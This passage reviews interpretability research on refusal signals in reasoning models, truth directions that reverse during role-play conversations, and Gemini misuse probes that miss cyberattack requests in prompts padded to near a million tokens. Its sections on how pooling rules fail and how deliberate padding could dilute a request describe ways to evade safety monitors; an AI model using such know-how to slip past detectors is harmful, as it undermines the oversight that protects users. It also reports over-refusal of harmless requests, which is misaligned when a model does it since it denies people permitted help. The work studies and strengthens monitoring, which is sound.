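Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a sharp drop in the refusal signal in some of the same models, but at the start of the reasoning rather than the end. The token in their title is the first one the model generates, not the first input token, which acts as an attention sink. They took refusal directions from ordinary chat models and measured how far the activations of those models and related reasoning models pointed along them, averaged over layers. The two scores stayed fairly close while the models read a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's score fell while the chat model's stayed high.

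To compare models, they divided the growth of the gap between the two scores by the average size of the four scores. For example, if both models score 2 before the first token, and then the chat model stays at 2 while the reasoning model falls to 0, the gap grows by 2 and the average size is 1.5, so the result is 133%. On 100 harmful prompts, the result averaged 189% for the distilled Llama 8B, 100% for the distilled Qwen 14B and 20% for the distilled Qwen 7B.

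The comparison is between tokens that serve different functions. The chat model's first token begins its answer, and for a harmful request it is often the first word of a refusal. The reasoning model's first token begins its reasoning and is usually "Okay" or "Alright", which Yang and colleagues note is the case even when the model eventually refuses. Some of the drop would therefore appear even if the reasoning model were no more likely to comply.

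Their interventions are better evidence that the position matters. Forcing the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related word reduced the rate of harmful answers on one test from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen 7B model. A learned vector in the same place, trained on 1,000 examples with the rest of the model frozen, reduced the rate to 2.2% in the Llama model and 4.8% in the Qwen model. A vector trained to go before the prompt instead raised the rate slightly in the Llama model, to 41.9%, and much more in the Qwen model, to 64.9%.

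The vector at the start of the reasoning also has drawbacks. The Qwen model refused 37.2% of harmless requests, up from 13.2%, and both models remained fairly vulnerable to jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues suspect that jailbreaks act earlier, by changing how the model judges the request, which fits Zhao and colleagues' separation of the two signals.

### Which tokens decide the outcome

Probes and projections depend on the direction a researcher picks. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) avoided this problem in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* by using only the models' written output to locate the refusal decision. They first generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers for each chain. The answers varied much less when the chain was fixed than when only the prompt was fixed, so the reasoning influences whether a model refuses.

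They then selected 32 prompts per model for which different chains led to opposite outcomes. They cut each chain after each successive sentence and let the model finish ten times from each point. In the distilled Llama 8B, the outcome was often settled after one sentence. Two openings with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in the distilled Qwen 7B. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually.

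A larger study points to an even earlier moment for most prompts. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes on the activation at the first reasoning token of four models and predicted the final outcome with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. The signal was weak earlier in the prompt and rose steeply just before the reasoning began. They also let models continue from part of a chain and computed 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of continuations that end in refusal. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2. A value of 0.2 for a single prompt means that about 95% of its continuations had the same outcome.

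Both studies tested GPT-OSS-20B, and their results look different partly because they used different prompts. Ri and colleagues averaged over a broad set of prompts, including many whose outcome was never in doubt, while Yamaguchi and colleagues kept only prompts for which the reasoning determined the outcome.

| Study | What it tracks | Where the outcome seems to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A probe trained on inserted headers | At any depth, once a header gives the model a new chance to refuse |
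| Yin and colleagues | A probe trained on final tokens and applied everywhere | At the template that closes the reasoning, in models with a drop |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Outcomes after resampling | Often in the first sentence in the distilled Llama 8B, gradually in GPT-OSS-20B |
| Yang and colleagues | Directions taken from related chat models | At the first generated token |

The three studies in the table that track activations all find that a model can show signs of recognising harm and still comply, and that refusal signals change abruptly at the boundaries between parts of the chat format. They disagree most about the distilled Llama 8B. Yin and colleagues see the refusal score stay high throughout the later reasoning and fall at the end, whereas Yang and colleagues see the fall at the start. Their measurement methods differ enough to explain this. Both curves can be right if the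 probe mainly registers harm during the reasoning and the chat models' directions mainly register an imminent refusal.

The interventions don't conflict either. A change to the first token alters everything the model writes afterwards, and a change at the closing template alters how the model uses what it has written. Both can prevent a harmful answer, so the success of one doesn't show that the decision happens only there. The resampling results are the best guide to when an outcome becomes hard to reverse in normal use. They suggest that this usually happens early, at a point that depends on the model and the prompt.

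### Choosing the token for a probe

A probe returns a number at any token, even one where it has never been tested. A low number can have several causes, which require different checks.

| Why the score is low | How to check |
|---|---|
| The text is benign | Have people or a separate classifier judge the text |
| The model registers harm but isn't about to refuse | Test the probe on harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused |
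| The information is easier to read at another token | Train probes at other format positions, including an inserted header |
| The information is there, but in a form the probe doesn't fit | Train a new probe at the same token |

The last check matters because probes can fail after small format changes. In a control experiment with random networks, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) applied fixed probes to new numbered text and got accuracies of 21% to 29%. Removing the numbers from the same text lowered accuracy to 11% or 12%. The removal also shifted the tokens and shortened the distance to the token the probe read, so the missing numbers may not be the only cause of the drop. According to the paper, such a failure doesn't show that the information is gone.

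Updating a model can have a similar effect, which may be larger at some tokens than at others. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied probes from base models to the same models after post-training, the stage that turns them into assistants. For judgements about who wrote a text, the probes' sensitivity, measured as the separation between the two classes, fell by 0.7 to 1.9 standard deviations at the last prompt token in the upper third of the network. New probes trained on the updated models could still read the information there, but in four of six model families they did so less well than before on at least one set of texts. Refusal probes often use the last prompt token, so it is a sensible place to start when retesting a probe after a model update.

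Which token to read depends on what the probe is for. To predict whether a model will refuse, the natural choice is the end of the prompt or, in a reasoning model, the start or end of the reasoning. A refusal probe is poor at catching harmful content because its score is low exactly when the model is going to comply. The last instruction token is better for judging a request, and an inserted header is better for judging an answer in progress. Zhang and colleagues' evidence for the header covers long answers. It does not cover changes over many turns or very long prompts, where pooling also matters.

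A probe that works at one of these tokens shows that the information is present there, but the model may not act on it. In the distilled DeepSeek model, the header probe detected nearly all harmful answers, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted the header and let the model continue, it refused less reliably.

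## A factuality direction that reverses during a conversation

Refusal probes give different results at different places in the chat format. A direction's meaning can also change at one fixed place because of the conversation's content. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones at the start of a chat. After a few turns of certain conversations, false answers on the conversation's topic scored higher on this direction than true ones.

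### Fitting the direction

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and then reword each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so a classifier could not gain accuracy by favoring either answer.

The researchers put each question into an otherwise empty chat twice, once with "Yes" as the assistant's answer and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. They trained a linear probe by logistic regression on 90% of the questions and tested it on the other 10%. The probe's weights are the factuality direction, and its score φ is positive when it classifies the answer as factual. Because the researchers supplied both answers, they could see how the model represents answers it would not have given.

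To summarise a set of questions, they used a margin:

margin = sum over questions of [ φ(question, right answer) − φ(question, wrong answer) ]

Here are invented scores for two questions about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions. The first is whether chakras show up on X-rays (the correct answer is no), and the second is whether the idea of chakras comes from religious texts (yes).

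| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, empty chat | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Religious texts, empty chat | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| X-rays, late in the conversation | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Religious texts, late in the conversation | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The margin falls from 8 to −5. A negative margin means that the direction still separates the answers but ranks them in the wrong order. If the direction had become uninformative, the margin would be near zero.

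The subtraction also removes any shift that affects both answers equally. If a longer context lowered all four empty-chat scores by 4, the margin would still be 8, although a detector with its threshold at zero would classify every answer as false. A simple drift with position therefore can't reverse the margin. One of the conversations did show some drift of this kind, with all answers moving somewhat towards the non-factual side.

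### Opposite day

The first test was a short conversation in which the user says it is opposite day and asks the assistant to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. The assistant agrees and then answers two questions wrongly. On general science questions, the margin shrank after the first turn and became negative over the next two. An ethics direction fitted the same way also reversed.

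The model's own answers changed too, with accuracy on general facts dropping from 99.0% to 11.8%. This suggests that the regression had found a direction that tracks the answer the model is expected to give. In an empty chat, the expected answer is the true one, so the two were the same in the training data.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted the direction again, adding an opposite-day version of every training question. They still labelled the answers by their actual truth, so a direction that tracked the expected answer would now get about half of the training examples wrong. They used this more robust direction in the main experiments. They also chose the layer partly by how well the direction classified general questions within the test conversations, which gave it a good chance of staying accurate there.

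### The conversations

The researchers next replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. At each turn, the researchers tested general questions and questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

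The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout, while the margin for topic questions became negative in both conversations. The model's answers followed a similar pattern.

| Questions | Accuracy in an empty chat | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
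| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret because the right answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. The drop on identity questions after the chakras conversation also makes sense, since the assistant had just claimed to be a god. A question should therefore count as "general" only if it is unrelated to the conversation, and a question like "Are you a large language model?" is not always unrelated.

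Four further tests varied the conversation:

- *Gemma's own replies.* The researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where its replies made this necessary. The topic questions reversed in much the same way, so it hardly matters who wrote the assistant's lines.
- *A two-sided argument.* In a scripted debate, two copies of a model argue for and against being conscious. The scores swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.
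- *A final correction.* At the end of the chakras conversation, the user says that the assistant has been under evaluation and asks it to review its replies, which it then criticises. The margin for chakra questions moved most of the way back but did not become clearly positive. The margin for general questions unexpectedly shrank, although accuracy on them was still 94.8%.
- *Stories.* The user asks for a science-fiction story and the assistant writes one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the scores very little. One about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed them more, but far less than the conversations did.

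The reversal appeared in nearly every layer from about layer 24 on, where factuality first becomes readable. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion one, which may be worse at using context. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it was unsuitable for the consciousness test because it answered only 52.2% of those questions correctly even in an empty chat.

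An unsupervised method did no better. It looks for a direction along which "yes" and "no" get consistent opposite scores. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of general questions correctly in an empty chat. After a conversation, many of these did worse than chance even on general questions.

To steer the model, the researchers needed a direction they could add before it answered, so they fitted another one at the token just before the answer. Adding it made "yes" more likely in an empty chat, but after the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely on questions about chakras. On questions about consciousness, it had a similar effect in both contexts. A steering direction that works when tested in one long conversation may therefore have the opposite effect in another.

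### Accumulated content or position?

At the end of the chakras conversation, a science question and a question about chakras have almost the same position index and context length, and their answers come at the same place in the format. Yet the margin keeps its sign for the science question and reverses for the chakras question. Position alone can't explain this difference, so it must come from how each question relates to the earlier text.

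The other experiments support the same conclusion. During the two-sided argument, the text only gets longer, but the scores move in both directions. The opposite-day exchange reversed the first direction in fewer than 100 words. The reversal therefore doesn't make the direction position-bound, because the content of the surrounding text matters more than the position.

The model was less accurate on chakra questions from the start, so they might be more fragile in any long context. Lampinen and colleagues tested each set of topic questions in its own conversation, so this remains possible. Asking the chakra questions after the consciousness conversation, or after unrelated text of equal length, would separate fragility from the effect of the topic.

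Two studies tested shorter contexts. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) took the vector that separates a statement's true and false versions, and measured the angle between this vector with and without a preceding passage. An angle of 0° means the direction did not change, and 180° means it fully reversed. Relevant passages generally changed the vector's direction or length more than irrelevant ones. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training also turned the vector further than passages that agreed, but the contradicting passages were longer, averaging 82 words against 51, which may have contributed a little. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that even unrelated premises and strings of random characters often changed a truth probe's output, so some of the effect of context may not depend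 on its topic.

Not every direction reverses during a conversation. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. On turns 2 to 10, the probes still separated the two ends of the scale in the right order for all 32 combinations of model and concept. The average scores drifted, mostly between the first two turns, and the separation for interest narrowed from 3.2 to 2.4 standard deviations.

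If a probe fails because inputs are long, training it on texts padded to that length may help. But padding won't reproduce a failure caused by what the assistant said earlier, so a probe that passes a test with 100,000 tokens of filler could still fail after three turns of conversation. Tests that ask single questions in an empty chat miss both kinds of failure.

### Three readings of the reversal

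The reversal could mean that the model's representation of truth changed, that the model is playing a role, or that the direction never stood for truth. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Reading | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The representation of truth changed | Any good truth probe reverses too. The model stands by the false answers when challenged and reasons from them |
| The model is playing a role | Scores follow the role and change quickly when it does. Text that doesn't assign the model a role has little effect |
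| The direction never stood for truth | It fails wherever truth separates from what it really tracks, even in short texts. A better probe stays correct in the same conversation |

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-playing as the explanation. It fits well with the two-sided argument, the weak effect of stories, and the similarity between replayed and real conversations. It fits less well with the correction, since the new role of critic brought only a partial recovery.

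Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for deeper changes. They used a truth probe to score false statements, with the scale set so that the probe's average is 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures raised the scores of the figures' mistaken beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model defended 14% of them. A second version became broadly misaligned after training on harmful material. Its scores for falsehoods that deny or excuse historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and it defended 56% of false statements across all the topics tested. Applying the same challenge after the chakras conversation would show which version Gemma resembles.

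Sturgeon and colleagues also found that prompts and invented biographical exchanges barely changed the truth scores, which seems to conflict with the reversal in Gemma. But the models and contexts differ. The biographical exchanges describe who the model is, whereas in the chakras conversation the assistant has already made claims about the subject of the questions.

Most of the evidence that the direction never stood for truth comes from short texts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. In Gemma 3 27B, one earlier probe had an AUC of 0.982 when the true answers came from the default assistant and the false ones from the character. When both answers followed the same character prompt, its AUC was 0.201, so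 it usually scored the false answer as more honest.

They traced such failures to other properties that go along with truth in training data, including obedience. In one test, the model was told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The probes compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The earlier probe scored the wrong answer higher every time. The training data for a new probe included questions where the instructions called for the wrong answer but the labels followed the facts. This probe had AUCs of 0.945 and 0.900 on the two character tests and 0.988 on the bracket test.

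This remedy is nearly the same as adding opposite-day examples, which did not stop Lampinen and colleagues' direction from reversing. The new probe was also trained on negated statements and applied at the token that closes the assistant's turn. Either difference could make it more robust, but von Klinski and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges. The most informative next experiment would be to run their probe at every turn of the chakras conversation, on the same Gemma model. If its margin stays positive, the model still represents the truth and the older direction tracked something else. If it also reverses, either the representation changed or both probes share an undiscovered flaw.

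Other work shows why one failed direction is weak evidence about what a model represents. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on ordinary facts in Llama 3.3 70B were close to chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, at detecting answers changed to please the user. A probe trained on all the paper's kinds of truth and lying together worked on all of them. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found a reversal that needs no conversation. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" ranked nearly all negated statements the wrong way round. That reversal disappeared in the middle layers, whereas Gemma's persists in later ones, so an unlucky choice of layer doesn't explain Gemma's reversal.

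The second and third readings can both be right if the direction tracks what the model's current character would assert, which is usually the truth for the default assistant but not for a self-declared god. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction of roughly this type in Gemma 3 27B. They fitted it to predict which of two tasks the model would choose, and it also separated true from false statements by about 1.9 standard deviations. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than benign ones for the default assistant, but 1.15 higher under an evil persona. Someone who had tested this direction only on true and false statements in a normal chat could easily have mistaken it for a truth direction.

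This combined reading fits the evidence best so far. *The Assistant Axis* describes a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its default persona, and this direction could be used to test the reading further. If roles drive the reversal, the margin for topic questions should fall as the model moves away from the assistant end of that axis.

### Latents whose topic changes with the text

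The factuality direction had one meaning in most contexts, but some SAE latents seem to represent a different subject in every text. Sun and colleagues found these latents in Gemma 2 2B, along with the ones that track distance from a full stop, and call them context-binding latents. They occur mainly in the middle layers, fire on long stretches of text and often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Since a latent's activation can't be negative, the SAE uses two latents to represent both directions along one line.

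The active latent in a pair often changes when the text changes subject. In one article, latent 7541 in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, and its partner 2009 fired on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 fired on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. SAE training treats tokens separately and gives each latent one fixed direction, but here the meaning of that direction depends on the rest of the document.

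To test whether the model uses these directions, Sun and colleagues gave it texts of at least 400 tokens and steered the continuation towards one latent of a pair. They removed both latents' directions from the last token, then added one back at twice its strength earlier in the text. Another language model judged whether the continuation was more like passages where the first latent had fired or passages where the second had, or answered that it was unclear. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the judgements that changed after steering shifted towards the intended latent.

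The researchers then compared judgements based on passages from the same text and from other texts. Across the 11 pairs that responded best to steering, the judge found 2.4% to 5.1% of continuations unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

Part of that gap is expected, because a continuation of an article about a casino will resemble other passages from the article whatever the latents do. The success of steering within a text is better evidence, since both sets of passages come from the same article. Even so, Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each latent has one general meaning that is hard to put into words. For example, 7541 might stand for background information and 2009 for current events, which would fit both articles. On either account, someone who labelled 7541 from the first article alone would call it a casino detector,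 although it fires on healthcare in the second.

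## Misuse probes that fail on very long prompts

Length alone can make a detector fail, even if the content it should detect stays the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found this problem in probes that Google DeepMind was developing to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. One common kind of probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in prompts padded to nearly a million tokens.

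### Short training, long tests

The probes use activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model computes these activations anyway, so running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge the prompt.

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. For each kind of probe, they tried 100 sets of random starting weights and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation prompts, which were also all short. They used the same validation prompts to choose the threshold above which a probe raises an alarm.

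To make long harmless prompts, the researchers took coding requests from ordinary users, had Gemini recall related code repositories, and put that code before or after the request. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made long attacks similarly, placing harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

### Five ways to pool

Pooling across all the tokens recovers information that no single position keeps, according to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). Let s(j) be the score of token j in a prompt of n tokens. The main rules in the Gemini study are these:

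- *Mean:* (1/n) × sum of s(j).
- *Attention:* sum of a(j) × s(j), where the weights a(j) come from a softmax over all n tokens. A learned vector determines how much weight each token gets.
- *Maximum:* the largest s(j).
- *Moving average:* E(j) = 0.5 × s(j) + 0.5 × E(j − 1), starting from E(0) = 0. The prompt's score is the largest E(j).
- *Rolling window:* the attention-weighted average of s(j) within every run of ten tokens. The prompt's score is the largest of these averages.

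The mean and moving-average probes compute s(j) as a dot product with the activation. The other probes first pass the activation through a small network. They also combine the results of several heads, each with its own learned vectors.

The table shows how often each detector missed attacks and how often it raised false alarms on ordinary prompts. The detectors in the last three rows are language models that received the prompt and written instructions for judging it.

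| Detector | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
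| Rolling window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

On short prompts, the probes look fairly similar. On long ones, the mean and attention probes miss most attacks, while the probes that take a maximum over single tokens catch nearly all of them but raise many false alarms. Only the rolling-window probe and the probe trained on long prompts keep both missed attacks and false alarms low.

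Small differences in the long columns mean little because they come from only a few prompts. There were 812 long harmless prompts, so the rolling-window probe's 1.23% false alarm rate is ten false alarms. The paper gives two counts of long attacks, 1,718 and 436, but the percentages for all detectors except the long-trained probe fit a set of 231 attacks. If 231 is the true number, the rolling-window probe missed seven attacks and the moving average missed four.

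A single summary score can hide the failure. Kramár and colleagues combine all their error rates into a weighted average, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count most. The attention probe scores 3.53%. A 20-head probe scores worse, at 4.50%, although it missed none of the long attacks. It did raise false alarms on 6.53% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues state a weight of 5 for missed attacks, but their totals match a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the 20-head probe would score better, at about 5.1% compared with about 7.3% for the attention probe.

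### Why averages miss the attack

Suppose that a harmful request has 50 tokens with a score of 10 each, that every other token scores −1, and that the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the mean is

(50 × 10 − 150) / 200 = 1.75

and the probe raises an alarm. At 550 tokens the mean falls to exactly 0. At 900,000 tokens it is −0.9994, whereas a harmless prompt would score −1. The attack has moved the score by 0.0006, far less than the likely difference between two code repositories. To bring the mean back up to 0, each harmful token would need a score of about 18,000.

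Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had described this weakness in 2025 in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They were building probes to detect requests about biological weapons, and proposed the moving average as a remedy.

An attention probe can give harmful tokens more weight, but its softmax dilutes them just as a model's own attention heads do. If the logits of 50 harmful tokens exceed the others' by 5, the harmful tokens together get 88% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens but only 0.8% among 900,000. The prompt's score falls from 8.7 to −0.9. Keeping half of the weight at the greater length would require a gap of ln(900,000/50), or about 9.8. Training on short prompts does little to push the gap that high, since a gap of 5 already works well on them.

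The probe trained on long prompts uses the same pooling rule and missed only 1.34% of long attacks, so a softmax over a million tokens can work if the learned vectors suit that length. According to the paper's text, attention probes raise too many alarms on long prompts, but in its results they raised no false alarms on 812 prompts and missed most attacks.

### Why maximums raise false alarms

Taking the maximum avoids dilution, because harmless tokens can't lower the highest score. But each additional token is another chance for a mistake. If a harmless token exceeds the threshold with probability p, and tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

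1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, this is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and about 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. To keep it at 0.1% for the longer prompt, p would have to be about one in 900 million.

Tokens in real text aren't independent. A file that sets off a probe once may do so a hundred times, while another file never does. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses the same formula for AI agents that attempt a task several times, and also gives limits that hold without independence. The overall rate is at least p and at most n × p. If p is one in a million and n is 900,000 tokens, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.0001% to 90%.

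In the Gemini results, the 20-head maximum probe raised false alarms on 1.12% of short prompts and 82.14% of long ones. The formula gives this increase if a long prompt provides as many chances for a false alarm as about 150 independent short ones. The equivalent number is about 14 for the moving average and just under 2 for the rolling window.

A threshold that rises with length could help. If token scores followed a normal distribution, a one-in-a-million threshold would be 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. Raising it to about 6 would return the false-alarm rate at 900,000 tokens to 0.1%. The probe would then miss attacks whose highest token score falls between the two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues used one threshold for all lengths, so their results don't show how well the maximum probes would do with this correction.

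### What a window adds

A harmful request usually has many suspicious tokens close together, whereas a mistake by the probe may affect only one token. Some rules separate these cases better than others. In the example below, all other tokens again score −1, and the tokens in a window have equal weights.

| Pooling rule | One token scores 10 | Ten tokens in a row score 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |
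| Moving average | 4.5 | 9.99 |
| Rolling window of ten | 0.1 | 10 |
| Mean over 900,000 tokens | −0.99999 | −0.9999 |

The maximum gives a single stray token the same score as a run of ten. The moving average halves the stray token's effect, and the window almost eliminates it. The false-alarm rates of the 20-head maximum, moving-average and rolling-window probes follow the same order, although these probes also differ in training and in how they compute token scores.

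How well the window protects against a stray token depends on the attention weights inside it. If the stray token's attention logit exceeds its neighbours' by 5, it gets 94% of the weight, and the window's score rises from 0.1 to 9.4. The probe must therefore be trained not to give very high attention to isolated words that only look dangerous.

The two versions of the moving average also use different scores. Cunningham and colleagues first convert each token's score to a number between 0 and 1. A single token surrounded by scores near 0 can then raise the average to at most about 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.9, it takes four high-scoring tokens in a row to trigger an alarm. The formula in the Gemini paper averages the raw scores, so one sufficiently extreme token can push the average past any threshold. This may have contributed to the false-alarm rate of 13.55%.

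A probe can also avoid pooling by reading a single chosen token. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by adding a question about biological weapons to the end of the prompt and reading the last token. They estimate that this method adds about 3% to the model's computation, compared with roughly 0.1% for the moving average. The two probes performed similarly. Reading one token relies on the model's own attention to find the harmful passage, and long texts can dilute that attention too.

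### Is the signal still there after 900,000 tokens?

The results mostly support the view that probes miss long attacks because the pooling rule loses a signal that is still present, rather than because the model no longer represents the harmful request clearly. The mean and moving-average probes are trained identically and differ only in how they pool scores afterwards, yet the mean probe missed 99.13% of long attacks and the moving-average probe missed 1.73%.

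A low rate of missed attacks doesn't prove that the signal survives in long prompts, because a probe could achieve it by flagging every prompt. The 20-head maximum probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts, so its result is weak evidence that the signal survived. The rolling-window probe's result is much better evidence, because the probe was trained without long prompts and still flagged about 97% of long attacks and 1.23% of long harmless prompts.

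Only requests placed after the padding test whether the model still represents harm clearly at a high position index. If the request comes first, the causal mask keeps its activations the same as in a short prompt, so the maximum probe score over tokens or windows can't be lower for the long prompt than for the request alone.

Kramár and colleagues don't report results for each placement, but the small number of misses limits how bad the results for any one placement could be. If the 231 attacks were split evenly among the three placements, each would have 77. Even if all seven of the rolling-window probe's misses had the request at the end, the probe would still have caught 91% of the attacks with that placement.

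The padding is a greater concern because it might set off the probe by itself. The researchers padded harmless prompts with code from repositories related to the request, and they used a similar method for attacks, so a request to write malware might be surrounded by code from security tools. The long harmless prompts came from ordinary coding requests, so they don't show how often security-related code causes false alarms. Running the same attack prompts without the harmful request would show whether the surrounding code is enough to trigger the probe.

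The thresholds were set on short prompts, which also complicates the comparison. The attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts, so a lower threshold for those prompts might have caught more attacks. Some of the failures that seem to come from pooling could therefore come from a poorly placed threshold. A new threshold would probably help the mean probe much less, since the attack hardly changes its score.

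An appendix repeats the comparison with thresholds that favour fewer false alarms. At these thresholds, the mean probe missed every long attack and the attention probe missed 92.21% of them. The rolling-window probe missed 9.96% and raised false alarms on 0.37% of long harmless prompts. Its advantage therefore holds at both sets of thresholds, although the error rates change.

The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tested about 2,500 probe designs, and both of the designs the researchers selected take maximums over tokens. The final one missed 4.76% of long attacks in the main comparison but 30.30% with the stricter threshold. This probe was trained only on short prompts, but the search had used errors on long prompts to choose between designs, so its results are weaker evidence than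 the rolling window's that a design can work at lengths nobody tested during development. The rolling window has a similar problem, because the researchers developed it using what they had learned from maximum probes on long prompts.

The results show that pooling causes much of the failure, at least when a compact cyberattack request appears next to a large amount of code. They don't show what happens when the harm is spread out. A separate test used conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns. The rolling-window probe missed 26.25% of these attacks, compared with 35.91% for the attention probe and 13.51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A ten-token window can detect such an attack only if the activations at those tokens already combine the evidence from earlier turns.

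An attacker could also choose the padding deliberately. Harmless words that attract a lot of weight in an attention probe would dilute the request faster than ordinary code does. Text after the request can't hide it from a probe that uses a maximum or a window, but text before the request might change how the model represents it. The Gemini tests on long prompts didn't include padding designed to fool the probe.

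### Training on long prompts, and asking a language model

The most direct remedy is to train on long prompts, which made the attention probe about as good as the rolling window but raised the training cost by a factor of 22. The difficulty is storing the activations. If a model stores 4,096 numbers per token at two bytes each, one layer's activations take up about 8 megabytes for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 8 gigabytes for a million. Thousands of long prompts would not fit in the training hardware's memory, so Kramár and colleagues had to move data in and out continually. A better pooling rule gives similar accuracy without the added cost.

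The paper also combines probes with language models in a cascade. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is above an upper threshold. A language model judges only the prompts in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, and the paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

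A cascade doesn't repair a probe that fails on long prompts. In the example with the mean, the long attack scores −0.9994, almost exactly the score of a harmless prompt, so the probe would be confidently wrong and the language model would never see the attack. With a maximum probe, the problem is cost. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the cost of their simpler cascade, in which the second stage judges everything above a single threshold, as

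total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second stage. At the threshold in the table, f would be about 1% for the 20-head maximum probe on short prompts and 82% on long ones.

Counting prompts also understates the cost, because the cost of running a language model depends on the number of tokens. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens and ten of 900,000. If it sends only the ten long prompts to the second stage, it sends 0.1% of the prompts but 47% of the tokens.

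The language model may fail on long prompts too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did better than the mean and attention probes on long attacks but still missed 55.41% of them, so it would be a poor second stage for such attacks. Flash missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones, but the long attacks came from a different set of requests, so this doesn't mean that length helped. Kramár and colleagues don't report the cascades' results on long prompts alone.

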